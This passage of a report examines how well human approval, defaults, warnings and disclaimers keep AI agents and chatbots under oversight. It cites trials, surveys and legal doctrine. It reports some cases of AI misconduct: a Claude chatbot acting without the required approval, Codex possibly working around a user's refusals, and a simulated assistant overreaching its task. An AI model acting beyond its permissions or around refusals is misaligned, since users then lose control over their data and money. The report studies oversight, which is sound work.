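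Anthropic found a related pattern among customers who build their own agents with its models. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as a task gets longer. Some of those customers may review the work later, in systems Anthropic can't see, so 67% could be too low. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic used the study to argue against laws requiring approval of every action, saying they would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

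### The trial with 1,053 testers

A trial with planted commands can measure whether people reject dangerous requests, which approval rates can't. For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approval had no effect.

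The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
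| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), little more than half a percentage point above the rate for auto mode alone. The testers were a poor backup for auto mode. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

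This calculation assumes that testers would have behaved the same way with auto mode running, but someone who gets three requests a day may read them more carefully than someone who gets fifty in an afternoon. The trial had no group that received only a few selected requests.

#### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Testers caught 143 dangerous commands and missed 910. If they had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179, which is only 36 more.

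Most testers who missed the command must therefore have missed it for another reason. They may not have understood it, or they may have already formed a habit at work of approving requests. A product that asked for approval less often would not necessarily help someone who can't recognise a dangerous command.

The decline could also have more than one cause. Anthropic did not report how it chose when each tester saw the planted command. If the timing depended on how many requests the tester got through, people who clicked quickly would be more common in the group with 50 or more requests. Randomly assigning the command's position would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of clicking quickly.

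#### What the design leaves open

The artificial setting is the most serious weakness. Testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the agent deleted a file. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have approved the command because they correctly assumed it could do no harm. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

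Each person saw only one altered request, so the trial also couldn't establish whether any individual was consistently careful. Anthropic didn't report how often testers or auto mode rejected safe commands in the trial. A fair comparison needs that rate as well as the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100% and be useless. Anthropic's announcement also didn't list the planted commands or give results for each type. Testers could have been much better at spotting commands that delete files than commands that leak passwords, for example.

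Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business users who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. An outside vendor ran the sessions, and Anthropic published enough counts for readers to rebuild the table. But Anthropic chose what to test, and it compared auto mode with ordinary permission requests rather than with the best manual design it could build.

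These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own work. They matter less for the comparison with auto mode, because real users would have to catch these commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match its 89%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports similar evidence from an independent experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions under one of several permission systems. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, a person explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task.

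Anthropic supplemented the trial with real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison avoids the trial's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

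### What developers say they do

Two independent studies from late 2026 asked programmers about their habits. The larger one, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, most of whom used Claude Code. Of all respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

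People who checked code carefully were not much more careful about their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. This difference could be due to chance. An agent can do damage that doesn't show in the code it writes, such as reading a password or deleting data. A developer's instruction to "review code and commands" therefore covers two separate tasks, and an auditor should measure both.

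Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. A survey taken at one time can't establish that knowledge makes people careless, but this one gives developers little reason to expect that listing dangers on a security page will make users review commands.

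Respondents who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved four types of risky action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

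About three-quarters of respondents also said they checked riskier requests, those to write, delete or gain extra privileges, more carefully than others. If they do so in practice, an average approval rate will hide it, because a few careful decisions about deletions are averaged with hundreds of routine approvals. Salerno and colleagues also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may want the agent to continue without asking, or may be tired or late for a deadline.

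Both surveys relied on volunteers, so their percentages don't describe programmers in general. People also tend to overstate how careful they are. Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read requests carefully, while Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The groups and settings differed, but the contrast is large enough that an auditor shouldn't use a survey in place of measuring how many dangerous commands people catch.

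### What permission records leave out

An approval log can only contain the decisions that a product lets its users make. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent permission requests and an automated reviewer that they could barely see or control.

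| Agent | Approval by the user | Limits on the user's control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Usual method when a tool is set to "Needs approval" | The chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork | Frequent requests | Users could not withdraw access to a folder within an existing session |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Required for every action covered by a permission setting | Users could not approve actions in advance |
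| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for actions in its remote browser | Users could not set permissions for that browser |
| Codex | Default method | Optional automated review applied to every tool in the session |

In the clearest case, the researchers set the Claude chatbot's permission to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. A technical record in the browser marked the action as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. An auditor who read the settings page would have recorded a human check that didn't always happen, and an approval rate calculated from the approval requests users received would have left out the draft.

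Michael and Roesner tested each product from the outside, so they could not determine how it decided when to ask. Their findings also date quickly, as OpenAI's newer permission levels for ChatGPT's connected apps show. The method is still useful because an auditor can repeat it with a set of harmless actions and compare the number of times the product asks with the number of actions.

A rejection can be just as hard to interpret. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a permitted way to finish the task or had worked around the refusals. A log would show several successful rejections, even though the interviewee did not feel in control of the outcome.

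### Whether review moves to the finished code

Fewer approvals during the work would matter less if people checked the result before using it. Some companies that use auto mode intend to work this way. At Adobe, for example, agents prepare changes to web pages and engineers receive the finished pull requests for review. That review would need to be thorough enough to replace the approvals people used to give during the work.

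*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used unusually good records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer. The developers mainly used the AI coding tool Cursor and then Claude Code. By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

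| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with a human comment nearly halved, but on these figures the number with a comment still rose by roughly two-thirds. The share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. A silent approval, like a click on "allow", might follow a careful reading or none at all.

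The decline affected other code as well as AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the rest. This suggests that reviewers had more work than they could handle, not that they trusted AI code more.

The share of the company's changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, so there was no obvious drop in quality. This supports the view that automated review can safely take over some human work, but reversals are a crude measure. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never be reversed. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. It ended before auto mode became Claude Code's default, so that change can't have caused the decline.

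How researchers count can also change the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Pull requests with signs of AI use were typically reviewed by humans less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. Anthropic's 97% has the same ambiguity because it counts requests, so someone who approves thousands of commands a month affects it far more than someone who approves ten. An auditor should also ask for the approval rate of the typical user.

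### Did the new default weaken oversight?

Critics can point out that the new default takes a decision away from people who didn't ask to give it up. Users who ignore settings will now see few of the actions that Claude Code takes on their computers, and newcomers may never learn to judge those actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. Anthropic lets users switch back, but defaults influence people who have no firm view.

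Wang, Li and Tian (2026) raise a deeper objection to automated review in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Only the user knows what the user wants, and a short instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves much of it out. An automated reviewer therefore has to guess whether an action fits, and even a better model would lack the information the user never gave. They also report that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined asked for approval while the agent worked, and none relied on a model alone to decide what was safe. Anthropic's move in August weakens this appeal to common practice, though Claude Code still lets users set their own rules and asks them about some actions.

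Anthropic's defence is that the old check had largely stopped working. Users approved nearly everything, a quarter of sessions bypassed the requests, and testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic adds that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. For users who had been bypassing permissions, auto mode adds a check. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, quotes two Anthropic employees as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, which suggests that staff believe this defence themselves.

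Wang and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis. They call users who face dozens of requests "OK-button machines" and consider current approval systems badly designed. They conclude that developers should improve the human role, for example by automatically filtering out the obvious cases and leaving people the ones that need judgement. Auto mode partly does this, since Claude Code can still ask the user after the classifier blocks something.

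For clearly dangerous commands, Anthropic has the stronger argument. The human catch rate in its trial was so low that even a large correction for the artificial setting would leave auto mode ahead. The evidence is much weaker for actions that are harmless in general but wrong for the particular user, because the trial didn't test them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky command. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people still contribute when reviewing them, so a product that dropped individual approvals but kept showing plans would probably lose less human judgement than one that dropped both.

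Anthropic could answer more of this with records it already has. It moved subscribers to auto mode in August and planned to move Enterprise customers later, so for a time only subscribers had the new default. Comparing the changes in serious harm, interruptions and rejected plans between the two groups would separate the effect of the default from other changes in the product. The comparison would have to include every session, not just those the safety systems flagged, and it would be more convincing if outside researchers could check the data.

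## Experiments on warnings, defaults and friction

Anthropic's logs record what Claude Code users did, but the users chose their own settings, so researchers can't tell from the logs how much any setting changed their behaviour. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning designs at random. An auditor needs results from such experiments to decide how many points to deduct for a hidden review button compared with a missing disclaimer. But few experiments have measured checking itself. Many measured a purchase, an opinion or a rating, so the auditor has to judge how well the results apply to checking.

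### Defaults and steering

Defaults have the largest body of evidence. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out design, where an option applies unless the person declines it, with an opt-in design. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, it raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

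The average is a poor forecast for any single product. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were inconclusive and two were clearly negative, and differences between the studies accounted for about 98% of the variation. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, and had more influence when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. A new Kiro user might well see Autopilot in both ways, and the default would then work against Amazon's written advice to start in Supervised mode. This is an inference, since the researchers stopped collecting studies in May 2017, before coding agents existed.

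Later experiments found smaller and less consistent effects. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an earlier study in which 82% of people agreed to donate their organs when donation was the default and 42% when the default was not to donate. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. Compared with that figure, the no-donation default lowered agreement by 37 points and the donation default raised it by 3. If most users would choose to review an agent's work when asked, a default that skips review could similarly reduce how many do so, and a setup screen with nothing preselected could avoid this.

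The new experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* varied how long people had to decide. Defaults that favoured the desired behaviour had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they had longer. This makes the effect of a default permission mode hard to predict, because a subscriber has months to reconsider the setting but may spend less than a minute thinking about it.

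Experiments on dark patterns show what happens when designers add pressure to a default. Luguri and Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 American adults a data-protection plan of doubtful value, and told them afterwards that the offer was fake. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild condition, the screen recommended accepting, and people who wanted to decline had to click through further screens. The aggressive condition added more screens and forced waits. Strahilevitz (2022) reported the results to California's privacy regulator:

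| Condition | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance, and people with less education were more susceptible to it. The second column matters because pressure drove some people out of the experiment. An auditor who tests an AI product should also count users who give up, or the steering will look more effective than it was. The main weakness for an oversight audit is that participants were declining a product, which takes no further effort once they have found the button, whereas a user who declines "Accept all" still has to do the review.

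Because Luguri and Strahilevitz combined several tricks in each condition, these figures don't show which trick caused the effect. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) tested some of them separately in a field experiment, using a browser extension that randomly changed the design of cookie banners as participants browsed. Hiding the options behind an extra click increased consent the most, while designs that changed only the visual emphasis had smaller effects. These results are preliminary and come from people willing to install a researcher's extension, who accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns. Still, the results suggest that a review screen behind an extra click should lower a product's score more than a faint "Review" link beside a bright button. Automated audits may miss the more serious problem, because the AI agent that Sun and colleagues tested on data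 brokers' websites found every case of visual prominence but missed most hidden information.

### Browser warnings and habituation

The best field data on whether people obey warnings comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past more of the warnings that a site's identity could not be confirmed, a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

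These figures contradict the common belief that people ignore all warnings. They also show that the same kind of warning can succeed in one product and fail in another. The study can't establish why, since people had chosen their own browsers and visited different sites. One possible reason is that Chrome repeated the warning when a user returned to a site, while Firefox could remember that the user had made an exception. Users who continue past a warning may be right to do so, because many of these warnings concern harmless sites with badly configured security.

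Google researchers later redesigned the Chrome warning to make the safe choice prominent and the unsafe one harder to find. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) found in *Improving SSL Warnings* that most people still misunderstood the threat, but many more heeded the warning. Comprehension and behaviour therefore need separate tests, because an auditor who only asked users to explain the warning would have concluded that the redesign had failed.

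Repetition weakens warnings even when people want to obey them. This is called habituation, and it can happen without any decision to stop paying attention. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking over five days and found that attention to a warning fell each time people saw it and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, people heeded the warnings less over time, though warnings that changed their appearance kept more of their effect.

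Applying these results to AI products takes some care, because the browser warnings covered the page and required users to make a decision. A notice below a chat box saying "AI can make mistakes" does neither, so it probably has less effect from the start, and users may see it dozens of times a day.

### Disclaimers on AI answers

The decline in medical disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues measured matters for safety only if disclaimers change what people do. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether they do in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, with 400 American crowdworkers. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw pre-written advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong about as often as it was right, and answered again. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers.

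The first group saw plain advice. The second saw advice with the same sentence added to every answer, beginning "Remember to verify this information". The third saw advice with the words the model was uncertain about highlighted. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work it out. The table gives the results for the logic questions when the person's first answer differed from the advice.

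| Design | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| No final answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice. With plain advice, that is 0.66 divided by 0.56. A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. The other two designs raised resistance to bad advice slightly more than the disclaimer did, but people shown them also seemed to follow less of the good advice.

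There is only weak evidence that the disclaimer, the easiest design to implement, improved the ratio. Its effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons across designs, tasks and measures. Chance alone would typically produce one or two significant results in that many comparisons. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups, and no design improved the ratio on the bean task.

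The results of the bean task also depend on how reliance is defined. Bo and colleagues measured it using *weight of advice*, the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 400, reads advice of 800 and settles on 600 has a weight of 0.5. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of cases if any movement towards it counts as reliance, but in only 32.7% if they had to adopt it almost completely. The disclaimer significantly improved resistance to bad advice only under the stricter definition.

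Participants were also told not to consult outside sources, so nobody could follow the disclaimer. The disclaimer may have made them more cautious, but the experiment could not measure whether it made them verify anything.

Larger trials of labels above chatbots have been less encouraging. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a label that identified the chatbot as AI. The researchers ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Inattention doesn't explain this, since 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it correctly. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion.

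*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a more specific warning. The researchers recruited 2,800 people who had been in a dispute and had them discuss it with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One banner warned that the chatbot was sycophantic, and another also warned of the harms this can cause. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not change its influence on whether they thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship.

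So one specific disclosure worked and another failed. People hearing arguments about a policy can discount them after learning their purpose, but a banner may be too weak to influence someone in a quarrel who is hearing what they already want to believe. Neither experiment included a factual error for participants to catch, so the results bear only indirectly on checking. They do show that people can notice a label, remember it and even revise their opinion of the chatbot without acting differently.

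Giving people something to check may work better than telling them to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. The finding on sources partly conflicts with Microsoft's warning that their mere presence can make users trust an answer more. Both could be true if sources help people who open them and reassure people who don't, but an auditor would have to record clicks to find out. People in the study also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, so a more fluent model that makes fewer visible slips could be harder to check when it is wrong.

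### Designs that make people think first

Some designs, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing functions*, require effort before a person can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI system offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Depending on the condition, participants saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, had to make their own choice first, or had to wait for it. Other groups saw it immediately with an explanation.

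The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be least helpful to the users who need them most. The stakes were low and the AI was simulated, which limits how well the effect size generalizes to work with an agent or a medical record.

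Bo and colleagues found that friction can reduce the use of good advice as well as bad. On the bean task, withholding the final answer raised resistance to bad advice from 15% to 43% when any movement towards the advice counted as reliance, but it also cut the use of good advice from 91% to 67%. People took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw it plainly. Friction made people follow bad advice less often in both experiments, but the results don't show whether it helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes all advice less attractive. Bo and colleagues' control group may also have been more careful than ordinary users, because even participants who saw plain advice had first committed to an answer of their own, which is one of the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested as an intervention.

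All three of Bo and colleagues' designs, even the one-sentence disclaimer, lowered people's ratings of how helpful the advice was. Axon's chief executive described a similar reaction from police agencies to the planted errors in Draft One. A developer comparing two versions of a screen usually looks at satisfaction, speed or continued use, all of which it can measure within days. An error that a user misses may surface months later, in a customer's accounts or a patient's record, and the developer may never hear of it. If the developer keeps whichever version users prefer, it will tend to remove the designs that make them check, even if nobody decides to weaken oversight.

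Users sometimes have good reason to dislike friction. Waiting for advice on a trivial question wastes time, and a safeguard can't protect people who have stopped using the product. But some buyers have reasons to want friction. A hospital that pays for missed errors may prefer a slower tool if it can see how many errors each tool lets through. Developers rarely publish that figure, so buyers compare price and convenience instead.

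### Doctors reviewing drafted messages

Professional training does not remove the problem. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. In the simulation, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each draft before sending it. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

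On average, the 20 doctors missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. They missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so they must also have edited many and left the error in. This is direct evidence against counting edits as checks, which Draft One does when an agency requires officers to change a minimum share of the words.

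The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the drafts made these doctors less accurate than they would have been writing alone, or which design would have helped. The sample was also small, with 20 doctors from one region. Errors may be rarer in practice than four in 18, and people who seldom see errors may check less carefully. But a doctor who knows the patient might notice an omission that a stranger would miss.

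*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined logs from 75 health professionals at real clinics in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. This low rate isn't evidence of careful review, because the system produced drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, and a doctor may ignore a draft without reading it. An auditor needs to know how often doctors let an error through in the drafts they actually sent. Biro and colleagues measured how often doctors let errors through, but the New York logs only record how often they used a draft.

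### Three ways of supervising an agent

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared permission systems for people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 adults in the United States supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading private messages, buying a lounge pass or posting that the user was travelling.

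One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model had already allowed eight necessary actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Result | Approve every action | Automated review first | User's own rules |
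|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

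The rules themselves did little harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of what the assistant asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Twenty-three of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private data. Although they couldn't have known it in advance, "never" would have blocked both of the assistant's unrequested readings without stopping anything useful.

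The experiment can't show why this group approved requests so often. The wariest people may have already chosen "never", leaving only permissive people to answer requests, but this would explain at most part of the gap. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 participants received a request and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% would have approved, compared with 32% of the people who saw every request. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

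Assignment to groups wasn't fully random, because the researcher later recruited extra people only for the rules group. The result held in the original randomised sample, where the gap with full approval was 25 points, though only 16 people in that sample had written rules. Participants also had no money or private data at stake.

The automated-review group saw ten requests rather than 18, but blocked slightly less of the overreach than the group that saw every action. This doesn't support the idea that a modest cut in requests improves attention by itself. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause approval fatigue, though, since the clearest decline among Anthropic's 1,053 testers came after 50 or more. The wording of the requests also matters, because the assistant described each action in everyday language. These participants blocked more than half of the overreach when they saw every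 action, while Anthropic's testers, who had to read the planted commands as code, caught 13.6% of them.

### Why catch rate is the better measure

Measuring a catch rate takes more preparation than running a survey or counting approvals, because someone has to create the errors and know where they are. The experiments above give good reasons to do that extra work.

Self-reports can differ greatly from behaviour. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study trusted drafts whose errors they mostly missed. In the permission study, participants reported high control under all three systems, although one blocked much less overreach than full approval. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice, with a disclaimer in various positions or with none, and asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer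 and 3.12 for no disclaimer. The sample was small and highly educated, but the people who saw no disclaimer still reported that it had influenced them, so their ratings are not usable evidence about warnings.

Approval counts can rank two products in the wrong order. In the permission study, people who saw every action approved about 73% of requests and the automated-review group approved about 59%, calculated from the published averages. The automated-review group caught slightly less overreach, although an auditor with only these logs would conclude that it was stricter. Its approval rate was lower because the model had already removed eight harmless requests that people would nearly always have approved.

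An auditor has to report catch rate alongside the rate at which reviewers reject good outputs. The permission study did this, and participants completed at least 94% of the necessary actions under every system. The tester must also decide what counts as an error, and one judgement about what users want can change the results. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some users would be glad of that call, and 88% of the people who saw every action approved it. Without it, the approval rate for overreach when people were asked falls to 32%, 40% and 61% in the three groups, a drop of six to eight points that leaves their order unchanged.

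The inserted errors also have to resemble real ones, unlike Draft One's sentences about squirrels. A useful test would include a wrong date, an omitted warning and a plausible misquotation, and would report results for each separately, since a design may help reviewers catch one kind of error but not another. If reviewers miss an inserted error, testers must remove it before it reaches a patient or a court.

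### From one session to months of use

Nearly all these experiments lasted only minutes. The median participant in Bo and colleagues' study finished in under ten minutes, and the permission study took about eleven. The results therefore describe new users, whereas people who have seen the same screen hundreds of times do most of the checking.

Disclaimers probably lose the most effectiveness with repeated use. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to work best for new or occasional users, because people learn to ignore a warning that usually turns out to be unnecessary. This matches research on habituation, and it means the disclaimer's modest effect in their experiment is an upper estimate for daily users. They suggest showing warnings where errors are most likely, which would also make each warning more informative.

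A default has a better chance of lasting, because it works without people's attention. Its effect could still shrink as people discover the alternative. Anthropic's data from when manual approval was the default suggest this, since experienced users had turned on automatic approval more often than beginners. A default that skips review may last longer than one that requires it, because required review interrupts people and gives them a reason to change the setting.

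The effects of friction are the hardest to forecast. People who must write their own answer before seeing the AI's might become better at judging advice, or they might learn to type anything just to see the AI's answer. In the permission study, writing rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time, because setting up the rules took time. Over many days the time saved would grow, but the damage might grow too if people kept approving every request their rules left for them to decide.

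These results justify only rough weights. Hidden review paths and defaults that skip review deserve heavy penalties, and a generic disclaimer deserves little credit. A source or a comparison of changes deserves more credit if users open it. An auditor who wants a number for a particular product has to measure the share of errors that its users catch, first when they are new to it and again some weeks later. The second test needs different errors because the users will remember the first set.

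## The law on warnings that marketing or design contradicts

An experiment can show that a default or a slogan makes people check less, but not that the developer broke the law, because that depends on which law applies. In the United States, an injured person can sue a manufacturer over an inadequate warning or an unsafe design. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act against misleading marketing before anyone is hurt. In the European Union, developers of some AI systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A written warning does not by itself decide the outcome under any of these rules.

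### The duty to warn and the duty to design

A US manufacturer generally must take reasonable care to warn people about dangers that it knows or should know about and that users are unlikely to recognise. Judges and juries consider whether the warning describes the danger and its seriousness, whether people will notice it, and whether it reaches those who need it. The line "AI can make mistakes" below a chat box is easy to find, but it gives no idea which mistakes are common or how much harm they could do.

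State courts develop most of this law case by case. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises it in Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under the second Restatement, from the 1960s, a seller who gave a warning could assume that buyers would read and obey it. The third Restatement on products liability, from 1998, drops that assumption. A design is defective under it if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". So a company that could cheaply fit a guard to a saw can't rely on a sticker warning people to keep their fingers away from the blade.

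For a coding agent, this means an instruction to review every command would not excuse a default that let destructive commands run, if a reasonable alternative existed. The injured person would normally have to show that the alternative would have reduced the harm. Manual approval might not have done so, because testers in Anthropic's trial stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the company's automated classifier did. The injured person would probably do better to propose a stricter automatic block than more permission requests.

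Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that courts should go further and treat a system without friction as defectively designed if it makes operators complacent in high-stakes work. He starts from a formula that US judges sometimes use, in which a company is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). If a forced pause costs a hospital $2,000 a year and prevents a 1% annual chance of a $1 million injury, leaving it out is negligent, because $2,000 is less than $10,000. Htin points out that B becomes enormous when a developer asks people to verify something they cannot see, such as a pattern in a scan that only the software can detect. Courts have not adopted his proposal as a general rule.

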